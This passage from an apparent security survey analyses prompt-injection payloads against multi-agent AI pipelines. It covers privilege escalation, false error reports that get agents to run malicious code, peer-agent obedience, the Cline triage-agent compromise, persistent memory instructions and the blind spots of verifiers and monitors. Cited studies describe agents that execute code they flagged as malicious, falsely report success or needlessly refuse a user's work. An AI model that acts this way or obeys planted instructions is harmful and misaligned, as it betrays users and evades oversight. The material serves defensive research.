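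The "no" for the confused deputy in the last row is awkward, because an outsider has just used the payment agent's permission. The answer is "no" because the condition is applied to the manager, who is allowed to edit the list. For injected text, the condition should apply to whoever wrote the instruction: (invoice's author, approver list) ∉ R. The attack in *OMNI-LEAK* got past working access controls in this way, taking effect when an employee with the right permissions asked a question.

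We can apply the condition to the author only if we know which text the agent was following. Siu and colleagues define one function that identifies which inputs acted as instructions and another that traces each input to its source, but they present both as ideals that real systems can only approximate.

Their formal rule on sources also seems too lenient for permissions, because it accepts an action prompted by an untrusted source if the action serves the user's task. Yet they count it as a violation when a recipe website picks which of the user's payment methods a cooking assistant charges, even though buying the ingredients is the task. The example is a better guide than the rule. A large payment may well need another approver, but the supplier shouldn't choose the approver.

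### Routes to a privileged tool

The simplest route is an injected instruction. In an example from Kim and colleagues, hidden text on a news page leads an agent to delete files through its command line. The website's owner, who never had access to that machine, is able to use the agent's access instead.

Ji and colleagues tried injected instructions on three protected systems in their smart home:

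- SecAlign trains a model to resist injected instructions. When the researchers combined the owner's harmless request with a guest's instruction, the model was still easy to trick into opening the door.
- IsolateGPT confines each tool to its own compartment. It creates an extra compartment for the intermediate steps of a longer plan, and that one lacked detailed permission checks, so planted text could open the door from there.
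- CaMeL fixes the sequence of tool calls before any model reads untrusted text. The owner asked it to give their daughter access, using the ID in a recent message. The system read the message and granted access, in the planned order, but the attacker's text had replaced the daughter's ID with another.

These are case studies, so they show that the attacks are possible rather than how often they work. The CaMeL case matters most for lasting permissions, because the owner wanted every tool call and only the beneficiary's name was wrong. The same could happen in the invoice pipeline if a manager asked the payment agent to add a new regional director as an approver, using the name given in an email.

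An attacker can also influence an agent without giving it an order. Kim and colleagues call this data injection and divide it into two kinds. In an unsafe data flow, untrusted text ends up in a tool's arguments or in the answer, as the false account number does in invoice fraud. In an unsafe control flow, untrusted text determines what the agent does next. For example, a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide. The agent finds a fake guide and runs its command, which installs malware. The guide looks like any other, and the agent follows it because the user asked it to.

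Unsafe control flow is the more useful kind for escalation because it can lead an agent to use a tool that its task would not otherwise involve. For example, a manager might ask the payment agent to complete a new supplier's onboarding form that lists the supplier's account manager as a required approver. A filter that looks for commands aimed at an AI would find none in the form.

This is hard to prevent because following documents is often the agent's job. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) reports that agents from four model families consistently followed instructions planted in project documentation. It attributes this to how developers design such agents, not to a bug, and notes that restricting the agents' trust in documentation would impair their core function.

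In a pipeline, the request can also come from another agent. Ji and colleagues set up a system in which a user installs a third-party web-search agent. The search agent can't operate the house's locks, but its hidden instructions make it ask the other agents to unlock the front door before each search. The smart-lock agent then unlocks it. A search agent without hidden instructions can cause the same result if it reads planted text on a web page. The attack also worked on two other multi-agent systems.

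*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) traces this weakness to the usual hierarchy, in which subordinate agents carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently. An attacker who controls an agent with few permissions can use it to send instructions to agents above it or at the same level. In the invoice pipeline, the extraction agent has no tools that would be useful to an attacker, but the preparation agent treats the extraction agent's output as the company's own data.

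### False error reports

Agents also exchange messages about their work, such as status reports and errors, and an orchestrator uses these to decide which agent acts next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks on these messages.

In their main experiment, a user asks a multi-agent system to look at a web page. The page leads the system to download a file, and the system receives a false error report saying that the file can be viewed only by running it. The agent that reads files passes the error on to the orchestrator, which tries to solve the problem by giving the job to an agent that can execute code. Running the file would give the attacker remote control of the machine. The researchers tested five set-ups built on three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with up to four models from 2024: GPT-4o,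 GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They ran 60 trials for each pairing of set-up and model, repeating each combination of two user request phrasings and three error styles ten times.

Triedman and colleagues report average success rates of 45% to 64% across the five set-ups. Averaging the individual model rates in the same table gives somewhat higher figures, 49% to 77%. The individual rates range from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash in MetaGPT to 100% for GPT-4o-mini in one version of AutoGen, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular system.

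GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it outright, but ran it in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the set-up, when the request was disguised as an error. Established injection templates with the same goal worked at most 1% of the time. The method is a form of prompt injection with a new means of delivery, although Triedman and colleagues present it as distinct from indirect prompt injection.

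Refusals by individual agents did not reliably stop the attack. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but then reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself and added a comment not to execute it, but the executing agent ran it.

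On Crew AI, the researchers also tested a second payload, delivered in a similar way, that was meant to build a profile from the user's private data and send it to the attacker. When the payloads were delivered through local files, taking control of the machine worked in 54% of trials on average and stealing the data in 42%. Through web pages, the rates were 38% and 16.5%. Taking control succeeded more often in seven of the eight pairs of results behind these averages.

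That is the reverse of the weak pattern in Xu and colleagues' long con, where granting authority was the least successful outcome. The two results don't really conflict, because "escalation" meant running one file in Triedman and colleagues' study and changing access rights in Xu and colleagues'. Triedman and colleagues plausibly attribute the lower rate for theft to its extra steps, since the agents had to compile the profile, download a script and submit the data. An attacker who already controls the machine can copy the same data without further help from the agents.

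### Obedience to peer agents

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would obey a request from another agent after refusing it from a person. They gave 18 models access to a command line and tried to make each one install malware using a direct request from the user, hidden text in a document the agent retrieved, and a request from another agent that had read such a document. The system prompts included an instruction to work "efficiently and securely" but no stronger protection. The researchers tried six versions of the malicious prompt on each model and counted the model as vulnerable if any of them worked.

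By this measure, 17 of the 18 models (94.4%) were vulnerable to attacks from the user, 15 (83.3%) to attacks from the document, and all 18 to attacks from the other agent. Five of the 17 recognised the user's request as malicious but obeyed it anyway. In the document and other-agent tests, every model that ran the malware also answered the user's question correctly.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Only one model, Llama 4, refused the user and then obeyed the other agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the document but also obeyed the user, so they don't show greater trust in agents than in people. The results for individual prompts are slightly stronger evidence, since the best prompt delivered through a document worked on 77.8% of models and the best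 one delivered through a peer agent worked on all of them.

The researchers kept the agents' internal structure the same so that trust between agents would be the only difference, but they changed the system prompt. In the peer test, they used it to tell the model that other agents call on it to complete specific operations, so the model may have been doing the job it was given. A cleaner test would keep the prompt fixed and change only the label identifying the sender of the request.

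Triedman and colleagues used models from 2024, and Lupinacci and colleagues used models available by mid-2025. No one seems to have published a rerun of either experiment on 2026 models, so their rates shouldn't be used as estimates for current systems. Xu and colleagues got 2026 agents to grant authority, which suggests that the general weakness remains, though they didn't test trust between agents.

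### Why attackers want permissions

Attackers usually want permissions so that they can do something else. Suppose the payment agent has added the attacker as an approver. A month later, he sends a forged invoice and approves the payment himself. Every agent does its normal job, and the records show approval by someone on the list. The invoice has no hidden text, so a filter for injected instructions would find nothing in it, and the original PDF may no longer exist.

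The new permission lets the attacker do more, and it remains in effect after the text that produced it is gone. It also makes the fraud look authorised, so later checks that rely on the list are less likely to catch it. A researcher who tested the pipeline on only the first invoice and counted only stolen money would record the attack as a failure.

The October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed this order on a much larger scale. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers first compromised an engineer's computer through a fake recruitment process. On 20 October, they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. Constantin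 describes no planted text, so this is not a known case of prompt injection, but it shows how access gained partly through an AI tool can lead to a theft days later.

A company can completely undo privilege escalation, unlike data exfiltration, if it finds and removes the new permission before anyone uses it.

### The Cline incident

In one of the best-documented cases of privilege escalation, an agent's permissions gave access to more powerful ones at Cline, which makes an open-source AI coding tool. In February 2026, the company failed to identify the right credential to revoke.

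On 21 December 2025, Cline set up an agent running Claude to sort the bug reports that users file on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent that read it had access to a command line. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) concludes that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access."

The agent's own permissions looked modest. It could read the code but not change it, and it could write to bug reports. However, the job it ran in shared a cache of temporary files with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. An attacker who controlled the first job could plant files that the second would load, and the second held the credentials for publishing software. In Siu and colleagues' notation, (sorting agent, publishing credentials) was not in R, but each step of this path was:

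any GitHub user → sorting agent → shared cache → nightly release job → publishing credentials.

Checking each agent's direct permissions would therefore have missed the problem. A review has to follow every path through R, including those that pass through a cache. The credentials for test releases could also publish ordinary releases, so the last step gave more access than it appeared to.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes several attempts to reach the company over the next five weeks. Khan also tested the entry point on his own copy of the project. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, carried out his planted instruction every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. This model is newer than any in the studies by Triedman and Lupinacci. Khan disguised the injection as a tool error,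 much like the false reports that Triedman and colleagues used.

Khan published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which developers install its command-line tool. The exposed token stayed active. The next day, someone wrote anonymously to Khan claiming to have working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old credentials.

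On 17 February, eight days after the agent was gone, an unknown party used the remaining token to publish a new version of the command-line tool. It was available for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports around 4,000 downloads. The new version's only functional change was to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on each developer's computer without asking.

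The attacker probably got the token through the sorting agent. Khan found signs that someone tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and he calls the agent the most obvious way in but leaves the question open. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, concludes that the attacker discovered Khan's test before he published it and then used the same flaw.

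The investigators also disagree about how severe the incident was. Cline rates the effect on users as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and no user data was taken, while the separate investigation considers the incident as serious as one of this kind can be. Cline's rating is reasonable for the harm that occurred, but it understates the access the attacker had gained, since the attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware to the same 4,000 or so installations. Cline now publishes to npm without long-lived tokens and, when it replaces a credential, tests that the old one no longer works.

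## Other payloads: altered data, disrupted work, disabled safeguards and persistence

Computer security traditionally protects three properties of a system. Confidentiality means only entitled people can read its data. Integrity means its data and results are correct and change only when they should. Availability means the system works when someone needs it. Stealing the supplier list breaks confidentiality, and swapping the bank account breaks integrity. Privilege escalation doesn't fit any of the three well, so a fourth property, authorisation, is useful. It means the system uses and grants only the permissions that the task and the requester warrant.

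Escalation also overlaps with the other classes. Adding an outsider to the approver list breaks authorisation and also integrity, because the list is now wrong. The outsider can then take money or block payments. Labelling a payload with every property it breaks is therefore better than forcing it into one class. The swapped account gets {integrity}, and the added approver gets {integrity, authorisation}. The theft in *OMNI-LEAK* gets {confidentiality, authorisation}, because the database agent used an employee's access to fetch numbers for someone without access.

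### Altered data

Some attackers want to damage records without collecting anything. Planted text could make the preparation agent change a rival supplier's payment terms from 30 days to 90, or delete the rival's open purchase orders. The attacker's own invoice can be correct, so checking it reveals nothing. The rival will probably notice first, when the money doesn't arrive. A backup restores deleted records, but an altered record is harder to repair, because the company must work out when it changed and correct every payment scheduled since.

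A false value in a message between agents may also disappear before it does any harm. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, tested groups of four agents that pass a task along, each doing part of it and choosing who goes next. They made one agent hostile directly instead of planting text for it to read, so their results cover only what happens after a payload is delivered. On OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, when the hostile agent answered the user directly, the answer was always wrong. When it only corrupted an intermediate result, the final answer was wrong in 46% of runs. On the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, the figure was 86%, though from only about 20 runs.

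### Disrupted work

Few of the attack papers that Wang and colleagues surveyed concern availability, but injected text meant to disrupt systems is common on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) sorts injected text from web pages by its aim, and the largest category, disrupting or degrading the system, has 8,894 instances. Of these, 8,469 only try to corrupt the output with garbage. Such pages often target scrapers and search engines, so the count is a poor guide to what an attacker would put in an invoice.

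If the pipeline stops, staff will notice the unpaid invoices, but wasted work is harder to spot. In one of Laws and colleagues' attacks, the hostile agent padded the task with useless text. On GPT-6.1 Sol, the agents had to read 7.7 times as many tokens, but the task took only 1.3 times as long, and accuracy fell from 91% to 84%. Whoever pays for the model would probably notice before the user did. In another attack, the hostile agent kept sending the task out and demanding it back, which multiplied the number of handovers by 12.

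An attacker can also misdirect the work, for example by getting the verification agent to flag hundreds of valid invoices. Staff would have to clear them by hand and might start approving invoices without reading them. The company can rerun disrupted work, but it can't recover what it spent on computing or undo a missed payment deadline.

### Disabled safeguards

Suppose a pipeline requires human approval for payments above £10,000, and planted text gets an agent to raise the limit to £100,000. Nothing is stolen that day, and every invoice may be genuine, but a later fraudulent payment of £50,000 would not need approval. Payloads that weaken a protection worked in more than half of the long-con attempts. The note in *SkillSafetyBench* that explained away account mismatches had a similar effect on one batch of invoices without changing any setting.

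The only symptom is a missing alert, so people are unlikely to notice unless they check the settings themselves. Restoring the limit takes a minute, but rechecking everything that went through in the meantime could take weeks, and some of those payments may be impossible to recover.

### Poisoned software and malicious tools

An agent that builds or publishes software can harm people who have never used the agent. In the altered package from Cline, the program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release, so inspecting only the program would not have revealed the change. Withdrawing the package didn't remove OpenClaw from machines where it was already installed, so users had to remove it themselves. The company audited about two months of releases to find out whether the attacker had changed anything else.

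Attackers can also publish a malicious tool and wait for people to install it. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, catalogue 13 things such a tool might do:

- **Confidentiality:** send the user's request and the agent's activity to a remote server, save them locally for later collection, send out local files, search for credentials, or use the credentials it finds.
- **Integrity:** insert false records into the agent's memory or knowledge base, delete files, delete database records, or download a program.
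- **Availability:** use up the processor, use up the graphics processor, delay the reply, or encrypt files.

The tool's code does the harm, so the model only has to pick the tool and never has to follow a suspicious instruction. Hu and colleagues got coding models to write 100 working examples of each behaviour. Commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, could produce one for one to four cents.

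They then ran security scanners on the examples, and the results depended heavily on the payload. Cisco's scanner missed at most 7% of the tools in each of the four groups that contact an outside server, but at least 91% in each of the other nine. It rarely raised false alarms, so it seems to recognise outside contact well but little else. The pattern was less clear when the researchers hid the same code inside real tools. Combining six scanners caught far more, but also flagged 51% to 82% of harmless code repositories, depending on their type.

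### Instructions that stay in memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions. If planted text gets an agent to write an instruction into its notes, the agent may follow it long after the original email or web page is gone. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a carryover attack and introduces a benchmark for it, CarryoverBench.

Their agent ran on Nanobot, an open-source personal assistant with two kinds of lasting notes. The software puts the memory file in front of the model in every session. The task list is for work without a user: a timer wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, and tells it to carry out whatever is on the list. The benchmark has 12 scenarios, such as banking and travel booking, and 101 attacks. Of these, 35 try to cause harm at once, 30 go through the task list and 36 through memory. The researchers measured planting and later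 obedience separately:

ASR = P(planted) × P(acted on | planted).

After each successful planting, they ran five fresh sessions. For each route, the table shows the percentage of all attacks that the agent planted, and the percentage of all attacks that it then acted on in the first and fifth sessions.

| Model | Task list: planted | First | Fifth | Memory: planted | First | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
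| Qwen3-235B | 93.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 30.6 | 36.1 |
| GLM-5 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The models differ greatly in what they will write to the file, but most usually obey an instruction once it is there. (GPT-5.4's 3.3% is one attack out of 30.) GLM-5 was the exception with memory, but not because it was safer. In one logged case, it had saved a rule to send copies of the user's social media posts to an outside address. In the next session, it told the user that it couldn't publish posts at all, although it had just done so. This stopped the theft but also the user's work.

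Xu, Wang and colleagues conclude that planted instructions don't weaken over time. The table roughly supports this, though the number of successful attacks on the task list fell by one or two for three models. But the files stayed the same and the researchers repeated the same request, so the five sessions are closer to five repeats of one test than to months of use. In the memory tests, the later request always matched the planted topic, so the researchers treat those rates as an upper bound.

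An attacker can make any of the other payloads persist. In one shopping scenario, a false customer answer on a product page led Qwen to save a new payment address, and the next order went to the attacker without the agent looking at the page again. If an agent acts on a planted instruction with probability t each time it wakes, the expected number of harmful actions after n wake-ups is n·t, and the default timer wakes it 48 times a day.

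Users have little reason to suspect an attack, because Claude, GLM-5 and Qwen still scored between 88% and 93% on the users' own tasks while under attack. Deleting the planted line ends the attack, but none of these three agents ever did so, even when the researchers told them that they could inspect and edit the files. Labelling the files as untrusted cut the planting success rate from 16.7% to 3.0% on Claude and from 78.8% to 56.1% on Qwen, but had little effect on how either agent handled instructions already planted. A general warning about saved notes raised the success rate of memory attacks on Qwen from 52.8% to 72.2%. Moving the memory attacks to another agent runtime, Hermes, lowered their success rate on all four models tested but did not eliminate it.

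Memory also weakens the information-flow rules from the section on exfiltration. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) points out that an instruction from an untrusted email may return from memory as trusted guidance. The system therefore needs to control what enters memory as well as what leaves through a sink.

The topic of a planted memory may matter less than which model reads it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 stored 28.8% of commercial manipulations, 28.5% of political ones and 27.7% of invented personal facts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three rates were between 8.0% and 12.4%. But all these payloads are meant to bias later advice, so the rates for theft or fraud may differ more.

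### The promptware kill chain

Real attacks often combine several of these payloads. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that prompt injection has developed into a way of delivering malware, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages, some of which an attacker may skip:

1. Initial access: planted text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: the text overrides the model's refusals, which is usually called jailbreaking.
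3. Reconnaissance: the text gets the model to find out what it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive for later use.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends new instructions.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or systems.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, moves money or does whatever else the attack was for.

Morris II, a worm researchers demonstrated in 2024, went through five of these stages. It arrived by email, used role-play to get past the model's refusals, stayed in the mail database, copied itself into outgoing messages and stole data.

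Brodt and colleagues apply the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, none with more than five stages. Their abstract reports 21 attacks with at least four stages, but their introduction reports 15 and their table by period adds up to 22. The table seems the most reliable, since the introduction's 15 matches the table's figure for 2025–2026 alone. In the table, the attacks with at least four stages are none of the 3 from 2023, 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025–2026. The rise after 2024, from 58% to 71%, is modest for a selection of prominent cases.

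An attack can also reach four stages more easily than it might seem. All but three of the attacks have at least three stages. Of the 17 that the paper marks as persistent, nine (including EchoLeak) only involve a poisoned document that the system may retrieve again. By that standard, a malicious invoice left in the accounts mailbox already counts as persistent.

The Cline incident is a good test because it isn't among the 36. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the attacker opened the malicious bug report on 28 January, closed it five minutes later and retitled it "user error". The altered package appeared 20 days later. If this reconstruction is right, the case clearly has initial access and an action on the objective. It also has persistence and lateral movement, but in ordinary software. The poisoned cache carried the attack from one job to another, and the stolen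 token still worked after Cline had removed the agent.

The other three stages are missing or doubtful. The agent already had permission to run commands, and nothing suggests that it needed jailbreaking. The attacker probably did the reconnaissance personally, by reading Khan's public test. There is no evidence that anyone sent the agent new orders later. The case therefore has four stages if counted generously, or two if only steps taken through the model count. The theft of the publishing credentials was the real escalation, but it isn't "privilege escalation" under this scheme.

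As in the kill chain, the injection started a longer campaign, but the prompt carried out only the first part of it. Brodt and colleagues make a similar point about two attacks in their own set, in which conventional malware took over after the model ran the attacker's code. Separate caches and a properly revoked token would have protected Cline, but clearing the agent's memory would not have.

### How the taxonomies disagree

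Researchers have no common scheme for classifying these payloads. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes. It finds that even the lists from the standards and security bodies NIST, MITRE and OWASP share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. Its own scheme classifies injections by how the attacker constructs the text and deliberately leaves out the attacker's goal.

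Two further schemes classify attacks very differently. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lists three attack goals: instruction override, data exfiltration and "behavioral manipulation", which includes actions outside the model's authorised scope. Chang and colleagues describe each attack by nine binary features, one of which is whether the text changes the agent's choice of tools or only the content it produces. The table applies six schemes to two of the invoice payloads.

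| Scheme | Swapped bank account | Outsider added as approver |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | integrity, as hijacking | integrity, as hijacking |
| Hu and colleagues | no category | no category; use of stolen credentials is under confidentiality |
| Laws and colleagues | integrity, as falsification | no category; an agent that appoints itself coordinator is under availability |
| Brodt and colleagues | final stage, as financial impact | no stage of its own; "privilege escalation" means jailbreaking |
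| *A Layered Security Framework* | probably behavioural manipulation | behavioural manipulation |
| Chang and colleagues | changed content | changed choice of tool |

"Hijacking" is especially confusing because Wang and colleagues use it to mean turning the agent to the attacker's purpose, which they link to unauthorised privilege escalation, while Hu and colleagues use it to mean using up the processor. The long-con study classifies a swapped account as a change to records, so a reader looking for fraud could miss it. Wang and colleagues are also inconsistent within their own paper. In the text they put 30 of the 37 papers under integrity, but in their table they put only 25 there and list five on getting past defences and one on identifying models under a separate label.

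These differences make it impossible to pool the published success rates. The rate for a category K is a weighted average over the goals in it:

ASR(K) = Σ w_g · ASR(g),

where w_g is the share of test cases with goal g. Suppose swapping an account works 60% of the time and running a stranger's program 20%, and two studies call both of these hijacking. If nine-tenths of the first study's cases are account swaps, it reports 56%. If only a tenth of the second study's are, it reports 24%. The agents are equally vulnerable in both.

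Two studies appear to conflict over how hard it is to change permissions. In the long-con study, granting authority was the hardest outcome to achieve. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which tests planted instructions that wait for a later turn of the conversation, "access bypass" succeeded more often than financial fraud: 47% against 36% on Grok-4.20, and 75% against 42% on Llama-3.1-70B. The difference may come from the tasks. Access bypass in that paper seems to rest on a single task in Slack, the workplace chat service, while the long-con study tested changes to access rights in eight office settings, so an average of the two results would not describe any real class of attack.

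The studies also define success differently. *Hidden in Memory* counts an attack as successful when the agent stores the instruction, whether or not it acts on it. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* counts a harmful tool call. Laws and colleagues report that GPT-6.1 Sol leaked 94% of another agent's relevant memories, as measured by word overlap. The 100% success rate in *MalTool* means that the malicious code worked when tested without an agent.

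## What a verifier can see of each payload

A verifier can judge another agent's work only from the input it receives, called its view, which may be a draft payment, a summary, a tool call or a complete log. Its detection rate is the share of attacked runs in which it raises an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean runs in which it does. A verifier that flags every run detects every attack, but its alarms are useless because it also flags every clean run.

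### The detection bound

Let P_attack be the probability distribution of the view in attacked runs, and P_clean the distribution in clean runs. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest gap in the probability they give to any event A:

TV(P_attack, P_clean) = max_A |P_attack(A) − P_clean(A)|.

It is 0 if the view looks the same with and without an attack, and 1 if a perfect test exists. A verifier that decides only from its view raises the alarm on some set of possible views. That set is itself an event, so

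detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P_attack, P_clean).

Deciding partly at random doesn't help, because it only averages over several such sets. If the distance is 0.2 and the company can tolerate false alarms on 5% of invoices, the verifier will catch at most 25% of attacks. A more capable model may get closer to that limit, but the limit can rise only if the verifier is shown different information.

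This is a standard result in statistics. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies it to detectors of AI-written text, and *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) applies it to monitors of multi-agent systems. The result covers one decision at a time. An attacker who repeats the same trick gives the verifier more evidence, and work on text detection finds that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples when the distance is δ. At δ = 0.1 that is around a hundred attacks, which is too many if a single attack can empty an account.

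*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) shows how much a check's success can depend on what it measures. In the study, agents wrote programs that play games, manage servers or compile reports, along with checks meant to detect failures. The researchers then changed the environment so that the programs failed. The checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed between 52% and 89% of the failures in four of the five task domains. For one of the games, the researchers kept the programs fixed and added checks on other recorded quantities, chosen at random. The share of failures missed fell from 51% with one added check to 3.6% with 32.

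Nobody was attacking these programs, so the rates don't apply to injected text. A general monitor that learned what normal runs look like caught most failures in three domains, but in those domains it also raised alarms in 52% to 69% of the cases where the environment had changed and the program still worked.

A verifier can't distinguish a harmful request from a legitimate one if both look identical to it. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves this for approval records. If two requests have identical records but only one deserves approval, a rule that reads only the record will get one of them wrong. For example, a developer approves a build command by name, but someone has changed the script it runs so that it also fetches something from the network. The record names the same command whether or not the script has been changed.

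One study compared 111 approval records with what happened when the commands ran, using six broad kinds of effect such as file changes and network access. In 40 cases the record left out at least one kind of effect that occurred. Adding general knowledge of what such commands do reduced this to 17, and reading the project's own configuration reduced it to 13. None of the 40 cases had evidence complete enough to tie a specific approval to a specific execution, so the gaps don't prove that any approval was wrong. Fuller records can also lead to many interruptions. In a separate test, a policy based on predicted effects required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, and in nine of those the command did nothing beyond what the simpler record already covered.

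### Applying the bound to the invoice

If the verification agent in the invoice pipeline receives only the draft payment, the distance between what it sees in attacked and clean runs is close to zero. The attacker's bank account is real, so a draft that contains it looks like any other.

Now suppose the verification agent has a supplier register that incoming documents can't change, and 2% of honest invoices come from suppliers that have just changed banks. The bank account will differ from the register in every fraudulent draft and in 2% of clean ones, so the distance is at least 0.98. If the injected text can instead get the preparation agent to edit the register first, the draft will match and the verification agent loses that advantage. A log of register edits that the agents can't alter would restore most of it, because few honest invoices lead to an edit.

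Even at a distance of 0.98, people still need to check the alarms. If one invoice in 10,000 is fraudulent, the company will see about 200 honest bank changes for each fraud, so an alarm justifies phoning the supplier but not rejecting the invoice automatically.

The independent record is still necessary even with a rule about where the account number must come from. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) proposes a system, AuthGraph, that sets such rules. Before the agent reads any outside text, a planner uses the user's request and the list of tools to decide which tool each important value must come from. A rule that the account number must come from the supplier register would catch a number copied from a PDF. But the paper excludes attacks that poison the authoritative source, such as the edited register. The same exclusion applies when the instruction is to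 pay whatever the invoice says, because the invoice is then the authoritative source.

The register does not help a verifier detect data exfiltration. If the intake agent emails out the supplier list and otherwise does its job, the draft payment is the same as it would have been without the attack. The distance between attacked and clean runs is therefore zero in this view, so a verifier that reads only drafts will raise alarms equally often in both, whatever model it uses.

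The attack changes what each agent reads, what it sends and who receives it. Processing one supplier's invoice normally requires reading one entry from the register. A run that reads 400 entries and then emails an outsider is very different from a clean run, but the verifier has to connect the two events to see this. Either one alone might be routine, since a monthly report reads the whole register and the intake agent emails suppliers every day.

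A verifier with a complete log may still miss an attack that is divided among several messages. Hu and Wang tested a trained injection detector on such attacks, using a score on which 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The detector scored 0.82 to 0.84 on crudely split attacks. When each piece resembled ordinary tool output, it scored about 0.5, and joining the pieces into one long text didn't improve the score. A test of whether the pieces could fit together into a single object scored 1.0. The attacks in these experiments assemble into code, and Hu and Wang leave open how to find the right form to test for with other kinds of harm.

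A request that escalates privileges can look the same as an honest one. For example, the payment agent might ask to add a new approver and mention that the finance director has agreed. Checking the new approver's name against a staff list would stop some outsiders, but not a clerk who wants to approve her own invoices. The verifier needs proof of authority that injected text can't produce, such as a signed approval from the director that names the person and the exact change.

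It also helps if the approval names the agent that may act on it. *Approval Laundering* (2026), a study of coding agents with a title very similar to that of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, describes a main agent whose approval passes to a subagent that no one approved. Software can detect this by comparing the approved agent with the one that acts, but only if the record identifies the approved agent.

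Proof that a manager authorized a payment doesn't reveal fraud, though, because the manager can be tricked into signing a payment to the wrong account. Google's Agent Payments Protocol asks the user to approve and sign the intent, the shopping cart and the payment. According to *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), these signatures protect the execution of the payment but don't prevent manipulation of the reasoning that came before.

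### "Silence Is Endorsement"

A verifier often learns whether an action is authorised from another agent's message, which may have passed through a summary or a memory file. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested what happens when the claim that an action is authorised is kept but the warning that nobody has checked the claim is lost. This failure can happen without an attacker, although an attacker could exploit it.

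Hu wrote 40 actions that would be acceptable with proper authorisation and risky without it. They include giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard and approving a $9,800 invoice that has no matching purchase order. Another 16 actions were safe, such as adding a new employee to a shared calendar. A monitor, here a language model asked whether the action was safe and authorised, had to approve or refuse each action after reading a short note. There were four versions of the note:

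- **No claim:** the note didn't mention authorisation.
- **Marked unverified:** a planning agent claimed that the action was authorised, and the note marked the claim as unverified.
- **Mark lost:** the note stated that the action was authorised, without the mark or the planning agent's name.
- **Marked verified:** the note stated that the action was authorised and marked this as verified.

The table gives the average approval of the risky actions, in per cent. For the nine open models, this is the model's probability of approving. For the last two models, which Hu accessed through their providers' services, it is the share of approvals among five sampled answers.

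| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Mark lost | Marked verified | Rise when the mark is lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67.3 | 78.1 | 85.4 | 80.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.0 | 83.0 | 91.1 | 95.0 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 49.5 | 87.9 | 93.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 54.9 |
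| Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30.4 | 64.8 | 87.6 | 86.3 | 22.8 |
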